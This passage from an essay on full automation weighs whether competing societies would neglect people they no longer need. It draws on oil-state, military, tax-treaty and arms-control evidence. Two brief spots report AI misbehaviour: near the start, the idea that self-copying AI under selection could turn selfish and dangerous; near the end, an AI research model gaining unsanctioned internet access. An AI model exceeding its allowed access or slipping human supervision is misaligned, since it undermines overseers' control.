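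Boudry and Friederich argue that a regulated market is more like selective breeding than evolution in the wild. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments set standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its makers understand it poorly.

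Boudry and Friederich also agree with part of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations, selection could make them selfish and very dangerous. They compare such systems to domestic animals that have gone feral.

Boudry and Friederich's argument is about AI systems, and it works better within a society than between societies. A government can decide which companies and products survive in its own market, but no one has the same authority over states. Boudry and Friederich think it matters more who does the selecting than where the variations come from. If war and economic growth decide which states spread, the process is not like breeding, even though leaders plan their countries' policies rather than changing them at random. It becomes a little more like breeding when powerful countries punish conquest,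 as they have often done since 1945.

### What full automation would change

Differences in growth would appear much faster. If low spenders grew 6 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they could go from 10% to 90% of the world economy in about 73 years. But an economy growing at 30% a year would run short of land and energy long before then. If low spenders reinvested everything and grew a thousandfold before reaching those limits, while the rest always spent 20% of their income on people, the low spenders' share would rise from 10% to only about 31%.

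This complicates Assadi's suggestion that selection will regain its strength once technology stops changing, because economies that had stopped growing could not pull further ahead by saving more. Selection would then have to work mainly through conquest, collapse or imitation.

Societies could begin to copy each other very quickly. A ministry staffed by people may take years to adopt a foreign system, while one that runs on software might do it in weeks. This would help a society that spends more on people to keep up, because it could copy a rival's factories without copying its treatment of people. It would also let a frightened government copy harsh policies just as quickly. If every government ran on the same few software systems, a mistake could spread everywhere before anyone had seen how the alternatives worked.

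Conquest might also become more attractive if land and energy become so valuable that their owners refuse to sell. Occupation could become easier too. Fazal notes that few occupiers have achieved their long-term political aims, partly because local people resist. Automated police could suppress that resistance, and a conqueror that needed no local workers would have little reason to win people over. But defenders could erase their software and wreck their factories before an invader reached them.

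### When a society at 80% of its rival's size is safe

If a society keeps its spending on people fixed while its economy grows at 30% a year, its economy might settle at 80% of the size of its rival's, about nine months behind. In peacetime this is a small handicap. If the rival spends 4% of its income on weapons, the smaller society can match that amount by spending 5% of its own income.

If both societies spend the same share of their resources on fighting, one with 80% of the other's resources may be much weaker than that figure suggests. In a classic model of combat by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, every unit can fire at any enemy unit, so a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. A force of 100 would wipe out an equally good force of 80 and have 60 units left, because 100² − 80² = 60². If units can fight only one against one, strength grows in proportion to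 numbers, and the larger force would have 20 units left.

Defenders can make up for smaller numbers if they have fortifications or attackers must travel far. The table shows how many attacking units each defending unit must be worth for the sides to be evenly matched.

| Society's size compared with its rival | Units fight one against one | Every unit can fire at any other |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
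| 40% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 |

If each defending unit is worth two attacking units, a society 80% the size of its rival can hold out in either kind of battle, but one 40% the size cannot. If attackers have the advantage, even the society at 80% will lose unless it spends a larger share of its income on weapons or finds allies. Two allied societies of that size would together be 60% larger than the rival.

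A society that is able to hold out may still end up at war. Milner and Solstad model a dispute in which each of two states can back down or escalate. A state that backs down loses 1. If they fight, each state loses c and the defeated one loses a further 1, so a state would rather fight than back down if its chance of winning is greater than c. If c is 0.2, both states will escalate whenever the weaker one has more than a one-in-five chance of winning. A society 80% the size of its rival could easily have that chance and still be likely to lose. A much weaker society would give in without a war.

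If c is above 0.5, the two states cannot both prefer fighting to backing down, because their chances of winning add up to 1. Nuclear weapons can therefore protect a smaller society by making war too damaging for its rival, although each side may still try to frighten the other into backing down.

That protection could fail if the larger society used its nine-month lead to develop a weapon that could destroy the smaller one's arsenal in a surprise attack. To stay protected, the smaller society would need weapons that could survive such an attack, and hiding and dispersing them might matter more than the size of its economy.

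## How governments treat people whose work or military service they do not need

Even in a society strong enough to deter its rivals, a government that had looked after people only because it needed them could neglect them once it no longer did. No government has yet done without human labour, but oil-rich states can raise most of their money without taxing wages, and modern armies need far fewer recruits than the armies of 1916 did. Rich countries also support millions of people who have retired or cannot work.

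### Whether oil makes governments less democratic

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" takes its name and much of its support from research on oil and minerals. Political scientists have debated that research for 25 years.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that states whose fuel exports made up a larger share of GDP tended to be less democratic five years later. He used 2,183 yearly observations of 113 states between 1971 and 1997, and scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy. He allowed for income, religion, the state's earlier score and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. He estimated that fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, the level in Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola, lowered a state's score by 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect.

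Exports of food and other crops did not harm democracy in this way. Farming employs many people, and most of the money goes to growers and traders, whereas an oil field employs few people and its revenue often goes directly to the state. We would expect this difference if governments answer to people whose work they depend on. Ross also found that states became more democratic when more of their revenue came from taxes on incomes, profits and sales. But controlling for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so most of that effect must have some other explanation.

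Oil states may also differ from other states for reasons unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and allowed for lasting differences between countries. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy, and concluded that it might have done so in only eight of the 53 states that relied on resources.

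Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found each side partly right. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries producing at least $500 of oil per person. Andersen and Ross point out that many of Haber and Menaldo's 53 states did become more democratic, but countries without oil did so faster.

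The timing suggests that oil harms democracy most when the money goes straight to the government, as returns on a state-owned stake in AI companies would.

If oil money weakens democracy, countries should become more democratic when they lose it. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading anyway for much of this period, but after 15 years these countries had still gained about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the trend among oil producers, and those whose production peaked after 1980 had gained about 13. Government revenue fell, protests grew and elections became more competitive. A state that lived on the output of machines might never go through this,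 because oil runs out but machines can build more machines.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that the curse is general. They think it is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and note that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical review of 29 studies that found a harmful effect overall. He adds that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico has successfully democratized since 1960.

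Researchers agree more on a narrower claim, that oil helps dictatorships last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find substantial evidence for it, although they see no consensus that a curse exists. Established democracies seem safer. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that found oil with combinations of similar countries that did not. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already very democratic. Researchers at the University of Sussex followed 1,255 leaders between 1950 and 2010 and found that giant oil discoveries helped leaders stay in office only where democracy was failing. A country that has strong democratic institutions before it automates may therefore have much better prospects than one that hopes to build them afterwards.

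### What citizens receive and what say they have

A government can deny people the vote and still build them hospitals. The table shows what citizens of six resource-rich states receive and each state's score out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

| Country | What citizens receive | Freedom score |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Public health care, free university education, state pensions | 99 |
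| Botswana | Cheap public health care and schooling, a state pension | 75 |
| Iraq | State salaries and welfare payments, little public investment | 31 |
| Kuwait | Free health care and education, subsidised housing, a government job for most | 30 |
| Saudi Arabia | Similar services, but fewer government jobs for the young | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Poor public services despite large oil revenues | 5 |

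Norway had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before it found large amounts of oil. Voters therefore already controlled the government when the oil money came. Freedom House's *Norway* (2026) describes free elections in which power regularly passes between rival parties.

Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, shortly before prospectors found its diamonds. By 1995 its mineral exports were 35% of GDP, the highest share in Ross's data. Yet it has held regular elections since independence, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout. So a country can keep its democracy after a windfall even if it was poor beforehand, although Botswana still has high unemployment and inequality.

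Iraqis have about as much political freedom as Kuwaitis but receive far less from their government. According to Arab News' *Iraq's budget deficit surges 346% as oil revenues slump* (2026), state salaries took 52% of Iraq's public spending in the first nine months of 2026, and social welfare took 23%. Together they came to about $44 billion, or roughly $950 per Iraqi. Argaam Weekend's *Evaluating the Fiscal Impact of Public Sector Compensation in Kuwait* puts Kuwait's public-sector pay alone at $32.4 billion a year, which is about $20,000 per Kuwaiti citizen. Much of this gap exists because Kuwait has more oil per person.

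A government with plenty of oil per person does not necessarily spend much on its people. Equatorial Guinea has a small population and had one of the highest incomes per head in Africa during its oil boom. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the government had spent only 2% or 3% of its budget on health and education in some of those years, while most of the money went on construction projects. The ruling family held shares in some of the companies that won the contracts.

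### Generous to citizens, harsher to workers

The Gulf monarchies come closest to supporting a population whose work they could do without. According to the World Bank's *Tackling the public sector wage bill in the GCC*, their citizens have received free health care and education, cheap housing and utilities, and an almost guaranteed job in the public sector. Hertog (2023), in *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf*, says these states share far more of their wealth through government jobs than in any other way, and employ substantially more people than they need. In Kuwait, 83.6% of employed citizens work for the government. Citizens accept authoritarian rule in return, according to the German broadcaster DW.

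Foreigners make up close to 70% of the Gulf's workforce, according to the Economic Research Forum. They do much worse than citizens, which is the opposite of what we would expect if governments treated people well because they needed their labour. Minimum wages often cover only citizens, and sponsorship rules that tie migrants to an employer have made them easier to exploit and underpay.

The Gulf therefore does not fit Duvenaud's thesis that governments look after the people they need. The economy needs migrants as a group, but an employer can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who protest. Labour seems to protect people only when they can withhold it and are hard to replace. Citizens have kept their privileges even though they are not very useful as workers. Rulers want their loyalty and fear their anger, and for a long time there were few enough citizens that rulers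 could afford to keep them loyal.

Some public pay still buys loyalty that rulers need. In Bahrain, the army, police and National Guard account for 55.4% of public pay. Hertog says almost all their staff are Sunni Muslims, like the royal family, although many citizens are Shia. A ruler with automated police would have less reason to pay for such loyalty.

The bargain has also become less generous. In Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, which have less oil per person than their neighbours, the working-age population has grown while government hiring has stalled. Young people who would once have expected a public job now compete with migrants for private ones. In 2022 Bahrainis earned a median of 733 dinars a month in government jobs and 462 in private firms. More than a third of Bahrainis in private firms earned less than 350 dinars, or about $930.

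Hertog suggests topping up low private-sector wages, and calculates that a 10% cut in Bahrain's public payroll would fund about 1,400 dinars a year for every citizen with a private-sector job. The obstacles were evidently political as well as financial. Al-Wifaq, a mainly Shia opposition party, had been an important partner in earlier labour reforms, but it left formal politics after the 2011 uprising. Citizens without the power to insist on a new arrangement had to wait for the government to offer one.

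### Whether mass armies made states tax the rich

Conscription gave ordinary people a claim on the state, which oil wealth did not. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested how much this affected inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. They found that top rates rose sharply when countries mobilised large armies, and that giving more people the vote had much less effect.

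They argue that states struggled to defend low taxes on the rich as fair when they were forcing poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profited from the war. Campaigners began to demand the "conscription of wealth". In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War generally raised their rates much less.

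This is good evidence that military need affected who paid for the state, but weaker evidence about spending on people, because wartime taxes paid mostly for munitions and ships.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studies 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concludes that technology was the main reason states wanted such large armies. Before railways, a commander could not feed and move millions of men. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. The researchers found little sign that the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the nation in arms, had changed the level of mobilisation by itself.

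The decline of the mass army is a partial test of what happens when states stop needing most of their people as soldiers. Britain released its last conscripts in 1963, and the United States ended the draft in 1973. Taxes on the rich then fell, which is consistent with Scheve and Stasavage's argument. The top American income tax rate dropped from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988.

Rich democracies increased spending on their people even as they came to need fewer soldiers, a need that is supposed to be one reason governments look after their people. Across the OECD countries, public social spending, which includes pensions, health care and benefits, rose from roughly 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 21% in 2022. Ageing populations explain much of the increase, and these countries still needed workers.

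### Schools before votes

The argument from need looks strongest for mass schooling, which began under rulers who had no voters to please. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan compiled data on 109 countries over 200 years. On average, state-controlled primary schooling appeared almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children had access to primary school before the transition, and becoming democratic made little difference to enrolment.

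Some statistical evidence supports the kind of story Duvenaud tells about Prussia's army and schools. In *Education and Military Rivalry*, Philippe Aghion, Torsten Persson and Dorothee Rouzet studied European countries over about 150 years and a larger group of countries since the Second World War. They found that governments invested more in primary education when they faced military threats.

Paglayan thinks rulers were often more afraid of their own people. In later work on Europe and Latin America, she found that governments tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars and other mass violence at home. They hoped teachers would turn unruly children into obedient adults, and she interprets Prussia's schools the same way.

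Automation would not necessarily remove rulers' fear of disorder, so a government that wanted obedient subjects might keep its schools open long after it had stopped needing capable soldiers and workers. Pupils might not benefit much from schools designed only to keep them quiet, and a government with good enough surveillance might not bother running them. But Paglayan's evidence shows that rulers can want to spend money on people they regard mainly as a threat.

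### Why governments extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation, that elites shared power because they feared revolution, has some statistical support. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied 12 European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in other countries as a measure of the threat, since an uprising abroad frightens a government but is not caused by that government's voting laws. Governments were more likely to extend the vote after such events.

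Adam Przeworski reached a similar conclusion about poor men in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a worldwide history of voting rights. He found a different cause for women's suffrage, which parties usually supported when they expected to win women's votes. That motive, like the one in selectorate theory, does not depend on whether the voters have jobs.

Military service and war work helped some groups win the vote, but they were neither necessary nor enough. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was at peace. Britain's reform of 1918 let soldiers vote from the age of 19 but excluded women under 30, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories. France depended on its women just as heavily during the war, but its Senate refused them the vote in 1922, and they did not get it until 1944. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet most of those in the South could not vote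 until the 1960s.

These cases weaken the claim that people have rights because the state needs them. They do not show that rights would survive if the state did not need people at all, because even the groups that waited longest for rights did essential work and could disrupt the economy by refusing to do it.

### Spending on people who no longer work

Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who will never work or fight for them again. OECD members spent an average of 7.7% of GDP on public pensions for the old and for surviving relatives in 2019, up from 6.6% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2023*. Italy spent about 16% and South Korea less than 4%. Payments to people who are disabled or too ill to work average roughly another 2%. These figures exclude health care, much of which also goes to the old.

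Pensioners also live above bare subsistence. According to the OECD, people over 65 have on average 88% of the income of the population as a whole, though that income includes private pensions and, for some, wages.

Spending on old people survives partly because nearly every voter expects to grow old and many already have elderly parents. Old people also vote in large numbers. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who both came to office wanting to cut social spending, achieved much less than they had hoped. Cuts hurt identifiable people, who organise against them, while the savings are spread so thinly among taxpayers that few notice.

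Pensioners can also say they have earned the money. A promise the state made to people when it needed them can last a very long time. The US government was still paying $73.13 a month to the daughter of a Civil War soldier when she died in 2020, 155 years after the war ended.

People who have never been able to work cannot make that argument, and they are a much smaller group of voters. They better show how a society treats people it has never needed. Governments do support them, but usually less generously than the old and with more suspicion. Applicants often have to prove repeatedly that they cannot work, and disabled people are more likely to be poor than other adults. Their support can still be hard to cut. In 2025 the British government dropped a plan to restrict its main disability benefit when many of its own MPs rebelled.

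After full automation, a generation would grow up that had never done a job or paid into a pension. Its members would be like people who have never been able to work, except that they would make up almost the whole electorate. They would need hardly anyone else's agreement to vote themselves support, but if elections no longer counted, they would have no past service to appeal to.

Pensions today may also depend indirectly on the need for workers. Workers who pay for other people's pensions expect younger workers to pay for theirs later, and a government that ended this arrangement would anger the workers its economy depends on. It is hard to tell how much pension spending is due to this and how much to voters' affection for the old, because no country has had one without the other.

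### How far the comparison with automation goes

Most oil states have never had to compete without outside help. Kuwait survived because a coalition expelled Iraq's army in 1991. The United States has long kept forces in Qatar and Bahrain, and Norway belongs to NATO. These countries also buy their weapons, machinery and much of their food abroad. Such a government can spend freely on its citizens without worrying much that a thriftier neighbour will overtake it.

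The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel has put the Gulf states under more pressure than usual. Iranian attacks have severely disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, on which Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain depend for their exports. *UAE, Oman finances strengthen as high oil prices offset regional conflict impact* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Qatar's oil and gas revenue in the second quarter was 97% lower than a year earlier.

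Gulf governments have so far generally protected their people from higher living costs. Báo Mới's *Vùng Vịnh tăng trợ cấp chi phí sinh hoạt cho người dân* (2026) ("The Gulf raises cost-of-living support for its people") reports that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman spent at least $6.7 billion more on subsidies and related support in 2026. Saudi Arabia's subsidies rose by 49% in the first nine months of the year. Aluwaisheg's *Saudi Arabia's upbeat government budget for 2027* reports that the budget gives about $145 billion to education, health, social support and municipal services, and about $70 billion to the armed forces.

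This is some evidence that danger from abroad does not quickly force states to neglect their people. But Saudi Arabia could still export oil through the Red Sea at high prices, and Kuwait and Qatar have enormous savings. Bahrain, which has neither advantage, needed help from the United Arab Emirates in April. In Iraq, where oil revenue fell by half, only about 4% of public spending went on investment, which would be a serious handicap in a long competition.

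All the governments in these studies also depended on people to keep them in power and run their countries. The Gulf states rely on migrant workers and police, and Italy's pensioners rely on younger Italians. There is fairly good evidence that governments can support people whose labour they do not need, for decades and at considerable cost, when they have the money and are reasonably safe. But it does not show whether they would do so with no human workers, soldiers or officials at all, or against a rival that spent nothing on its people.

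## Whether societies can agree to limit competition

Most of the states that spend freely on people they do not need have allies to help defend them. Automated societies might instead protect themselves by agreeing not to neglect their people to gain an advantage. Such an agreement could benefit every government that wants to look after its citizens, but governments often fail to make agreements that would benefit them all.

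### Why rational governments fail to agree

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to settle without fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and both think the first state has a 60% chance of winning. The first can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the second 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

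The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments may fight anyway, and Assadi applies his explanation to long-run competition. Governments have private information about their own strength. If each state in the example secretly has a new weapon and believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but a state that revealed where its missiles were hidden would make them easier to destroy. A state with no hidden missiles would also have reason to claim it had some.

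Governments also have no court to enforce their promises to each other. Even if both states accept the 60% figure, the second has to worry that the first will use its new territory to grow stronger and then demand more. Full automation could make this worse by letting the balance of power change within months. A fast-growing state may sincerely promise to leave a neighbour alone, but the neighbour has to guess whether it will keep that promise once it is ten times as large, and may prefer to fight before then.

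### When two generous governments cut their spending

Suppose two governments each value their spending on people at 4 points, and either can spend the money on weapons instead. If both buy weapons, the weapons cancel out and each government gets 0. If only one does, it gains and the other loses. The table shows one government's score for three sizes of gain and loss.

| This government | Its rival | Gain 3, loss 3 | Gain 3, loss 6 | Gain 6, loss 6 |
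|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps spending on people | Keeps spending on people | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Buys weapons | Keeps spending on people | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Keeps spending on people | Buys weapons | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Buys weapons | Buys weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the gain and loss are both 3, each government does better by looking after its people, whatever its rival does, so neither cuts its spending.

If the loss is 6 and the gain is still 3, perhaps because fighting destroys half of what the attacker seizes, each government wants to keep spending on people only if its rival does too. It should buy weapons unless it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely not to. Inspection could solve this problem completely, because neither government wants to cheat and each needs only reassurance that the other isn't arming.

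When the gain is also 6, each government does better by buying weapons whatever its rival does, so both end up with 0 instead of 4. Inspection helps only if it gives the victim time to respond. If the victim can always arm in time after inspectors catch a cheat, the cheat gets 0 instead of 6. A government then does better by cheating only if the chance of being caught is below one in three.

Repeated dealing can also help sustain an agreement. Suppose each government would respond to cheating by arming permanently. A government that cheats gets 6 once and nothing afterwards, while one that complies gets 4 every year. Complying is better if there is at least a one-in-three chance each year that the relationship will continue for another. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the chance has to be at least 58%. This assumes that the victim survives to retaliate, so the threat won't deter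 cheating if a year's head start is enough for conquest. The example also assumes that both governments care about their people, since a rival with power-maximising values would gain nothing from the agreement.

### Competition over corporate tax

Governments have competed more mildly over corporate tax. A country that lowers its rate can attract factories, or at least companies' reported profits, and its neighbours may then lower theirs. According to the Tax Foundation, an American research group, the average rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 24% in 2025. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano attributed almost all of the fall they studied in rich countries to competition, which intensified as governments relaxed controls on capital.

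Yet corporate tax rose from an average of 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue*. The Tax Foundation says governments generally made up for lower rates by reducing tax reliefs. Rates have also stopped falling: the average fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.2% in 2020 and was still 21.2% in 2026, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*.

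Under a 2021 agreement, companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million are supposed to pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. If a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes €5 million there and another €10 million in top-up tax. The country where it earns the money can collect the €10 million. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven that stays out therefore gives up revenue without lowering these companies' tax bills. By 2025, Bermuda, the Bahamas and four other places with no general corporate tax had introduced a top-up tax.

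This design removes much of the reward for undercutting other countries without requiring a world government. The OECD (2026) expects it to raise corporate tax revenue worldwide by 3% to 5% and to reduce profit shifting, in which companies move profits on paper to low-tax countries, by 23% to 45%. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares multinational companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. In the first year, the larger companies' tax rates rose relative to the smaller companies', with no statistically significant sign that the larger companies cut investment or jobs. Michel (2026) replies in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that it is too early to rule out harm to investment, and that the €79 billion to €109 billion raised in 2024 was far below forecasts.

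The agreement has survived American opposition, but only because other countries gave American companies special treatment. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, the government particularly disliked the rule that let other countries collect top-up taxes on profits made in America. After Congress proposed retaliatory taxes, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from two of the three top-up rules. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* reports that the 147 members of the wider negotiations accepted this in January 2026.

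American groups must still pay top-up taxes charged by the countries where they earn their profits. The Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) reports that Ireland is adopting the exemption but will keep charging American groups its own top-up tax. Ireland expects the 15% rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

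It is unclear whether the compromise will last. Rotfleisch & Samulovitch complain in *Canada’s August 2024 Draft Tax Package* that Canadian groups bear the full burden of complying while their American competitors largely do not. But Sarson, in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption*, thinks the rules leave other countries little room to demand the same treatment. Inspection is also becoming stricter. Countries have so far certified their own laws, but they will review one another's under a framework described in Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework*. Tax Foundation notes that governments are considering tax credits that the rules allow, so some of the competition may shift to those credits.

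So governments can limit competition by agreement. But they did so only after rates had fallen for decades, and the most powerful member won an exemption by threatening the others. An automated society that owned half the world's machines could make much more serious threats.

### Whether globalisation cut welfare states

Social spending in rich countries has grown as a share of GDP since 1980, so there is little sign that competition for investment has forced their governments to spend less on people. In *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998), Dani Rodrik found that countries that trade more tend to have larger governments. He suggested that people exposed to world markets want more protection from them. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg replied that small countries both trade more and have larger governments for their size, which could explain the pattern. In *Does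 Economic Globalization Affect Government Spending?* (2021), Philipp Heimberger pooled more than a thousand estimates and found no large average effect in either direction.

The evidence from poorer countries is more worrying. *Globalization and the Decline of the Welfare State in Less-Developed Countries* (Nita Rudra, 2002) studied 53 of them and found that globalisation tended to reduce welfare spending where there were many low-skilled and surplus workers, who found it hard to organise. After full automation, workers everywhere would be in a similar position, and welfare spending would no longer partly pay for itself.

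### CFCs and nuclear weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is perhaps the most successful agreement to give up something profitable. Countries have phased out about 99% of the CFCs and other ozone-damaging chemicals it controls. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

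Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. But countries had much less to gain by cheating than they would in an arms race, because making banned chemicals would not help them conquer a neighbour.

Governments have found it harder to agree about nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and no country would be able to veto punishments for violations. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Neither government was willing to rely on the other's promises.

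The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is less ambitious. It recognises five nuclear powers, and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have them, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Assadi points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power but cannot use force against a state that defies it. The treaty has also restrained weaker states more than the great powers, whereas an agreement to protect spending on people would have to restrain the great powers most.

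### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. They prefer it to a tax on income or consumption because it would spread the ownership of machines, and the power that comes with it, more widely. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People tend to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving less than taxing wealth that people plan to spend.

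If only one country introduced such a tax, it would grow more slowly, because its people would save less. Owners would also invest elsewhere. A yearly tax of 3% on capital would cut a 30% return to 27%, and an owner could avoid it by building the next factory abroad.

Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. The investor leaves existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the lower-tax country. If capital earns 5% a year, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 30% a year this would take about 16 months, and at 100% less than a year.

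Companies could also build automated factories almost anywhere, because the factories would not need skilled workers nearby. Other countries can punish a tax haven today with little economic loss to themselves because its real economy is small. A haven that attracted the world's robot factories might soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect international agreement on taxing capital to become both more important and harder to achieve.

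A country acting alone could tax land, which nobody can move, but income from land and other natural resources is still only a small share of world income. It could also tax residents on everything they own worldwide, so building a factory abroad would not lower their tax. But other governments would have to disclose what those residents own, and the richest might emigrate. Neither tax would stop a rival state from growing faster by spending less on its people.

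Trammell and Patel also suggest making people spend a minimum share of their wealth, so that the thriftiest do not outgrow everyone else. Governments could apply the same idea to states. If capital earned 30% a year everywhere and every state had to spend at least 20% of its income on people, no state could grow faster than 24% a year, so obeying the rule would not make any of them fall behind. Governments would probably argue about what counted as spending on people, since one could report barracks as housing.

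### Whether a world state is coming

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks competition between states will eventually end itself. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he guesses that a world state, with a global monopoly on legitimate violence, will emerge within 100 years. He argues that individuals and groups struggle to make others recognise their independent standing. With no authority above states, these struggles can lead to wars, which new military technology makes more and more destructive.

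Wendt expects the world to pass through five stages, each a response to the instability of the one before. A system of states becomes a society of states, then a world society, then a system of collective security in which states defend one another, and finally a world state. He accepts that governments can delay this process and choose between routes, but he thinks every route ends in a world state.

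Vaughn Shannon (2005) objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that this leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt was known for arguing that states themselves shape whether they become rivals, which suggests that they could also decide to stop short of a world state. Assadi sees a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of foragers to superpowers, but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Destructive weapons may help to keep states separate, because a country that can deter its enemies has less reason to merge with them. Automation could also weaken the struggle for recognition, since a government with automated police might be able to ignore people who demand recognition.

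Any body strong enough to stop the most powerful state from cheating on an agreement to limit competition could also dominate everybody else. Kant warned in 1795 that a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism". Governments could give the body a narrow task, such as inspecting weapons factories, and keep the power to punish cheats for themselves. That would make tyranny less likely but the agreement less reliable, because members might not dare to punish a powerful cheat.

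### Attempts to slow the AI race in 2026

Governments and companies have so far done little to limit competition over AI itself. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

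The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Without written terms, inspectors would have nothing to check compliance against. Even if both governments followed the rule, it would not limit how fast they automated their economies or how much they spent on weapons.

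Some AI companies have slowed down voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and the delay does not bind its rivals.

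OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It did so because a research model had gained limited internet access, not because it had agreed with its rivals to slow down.

### Whether AI could make agreements easier
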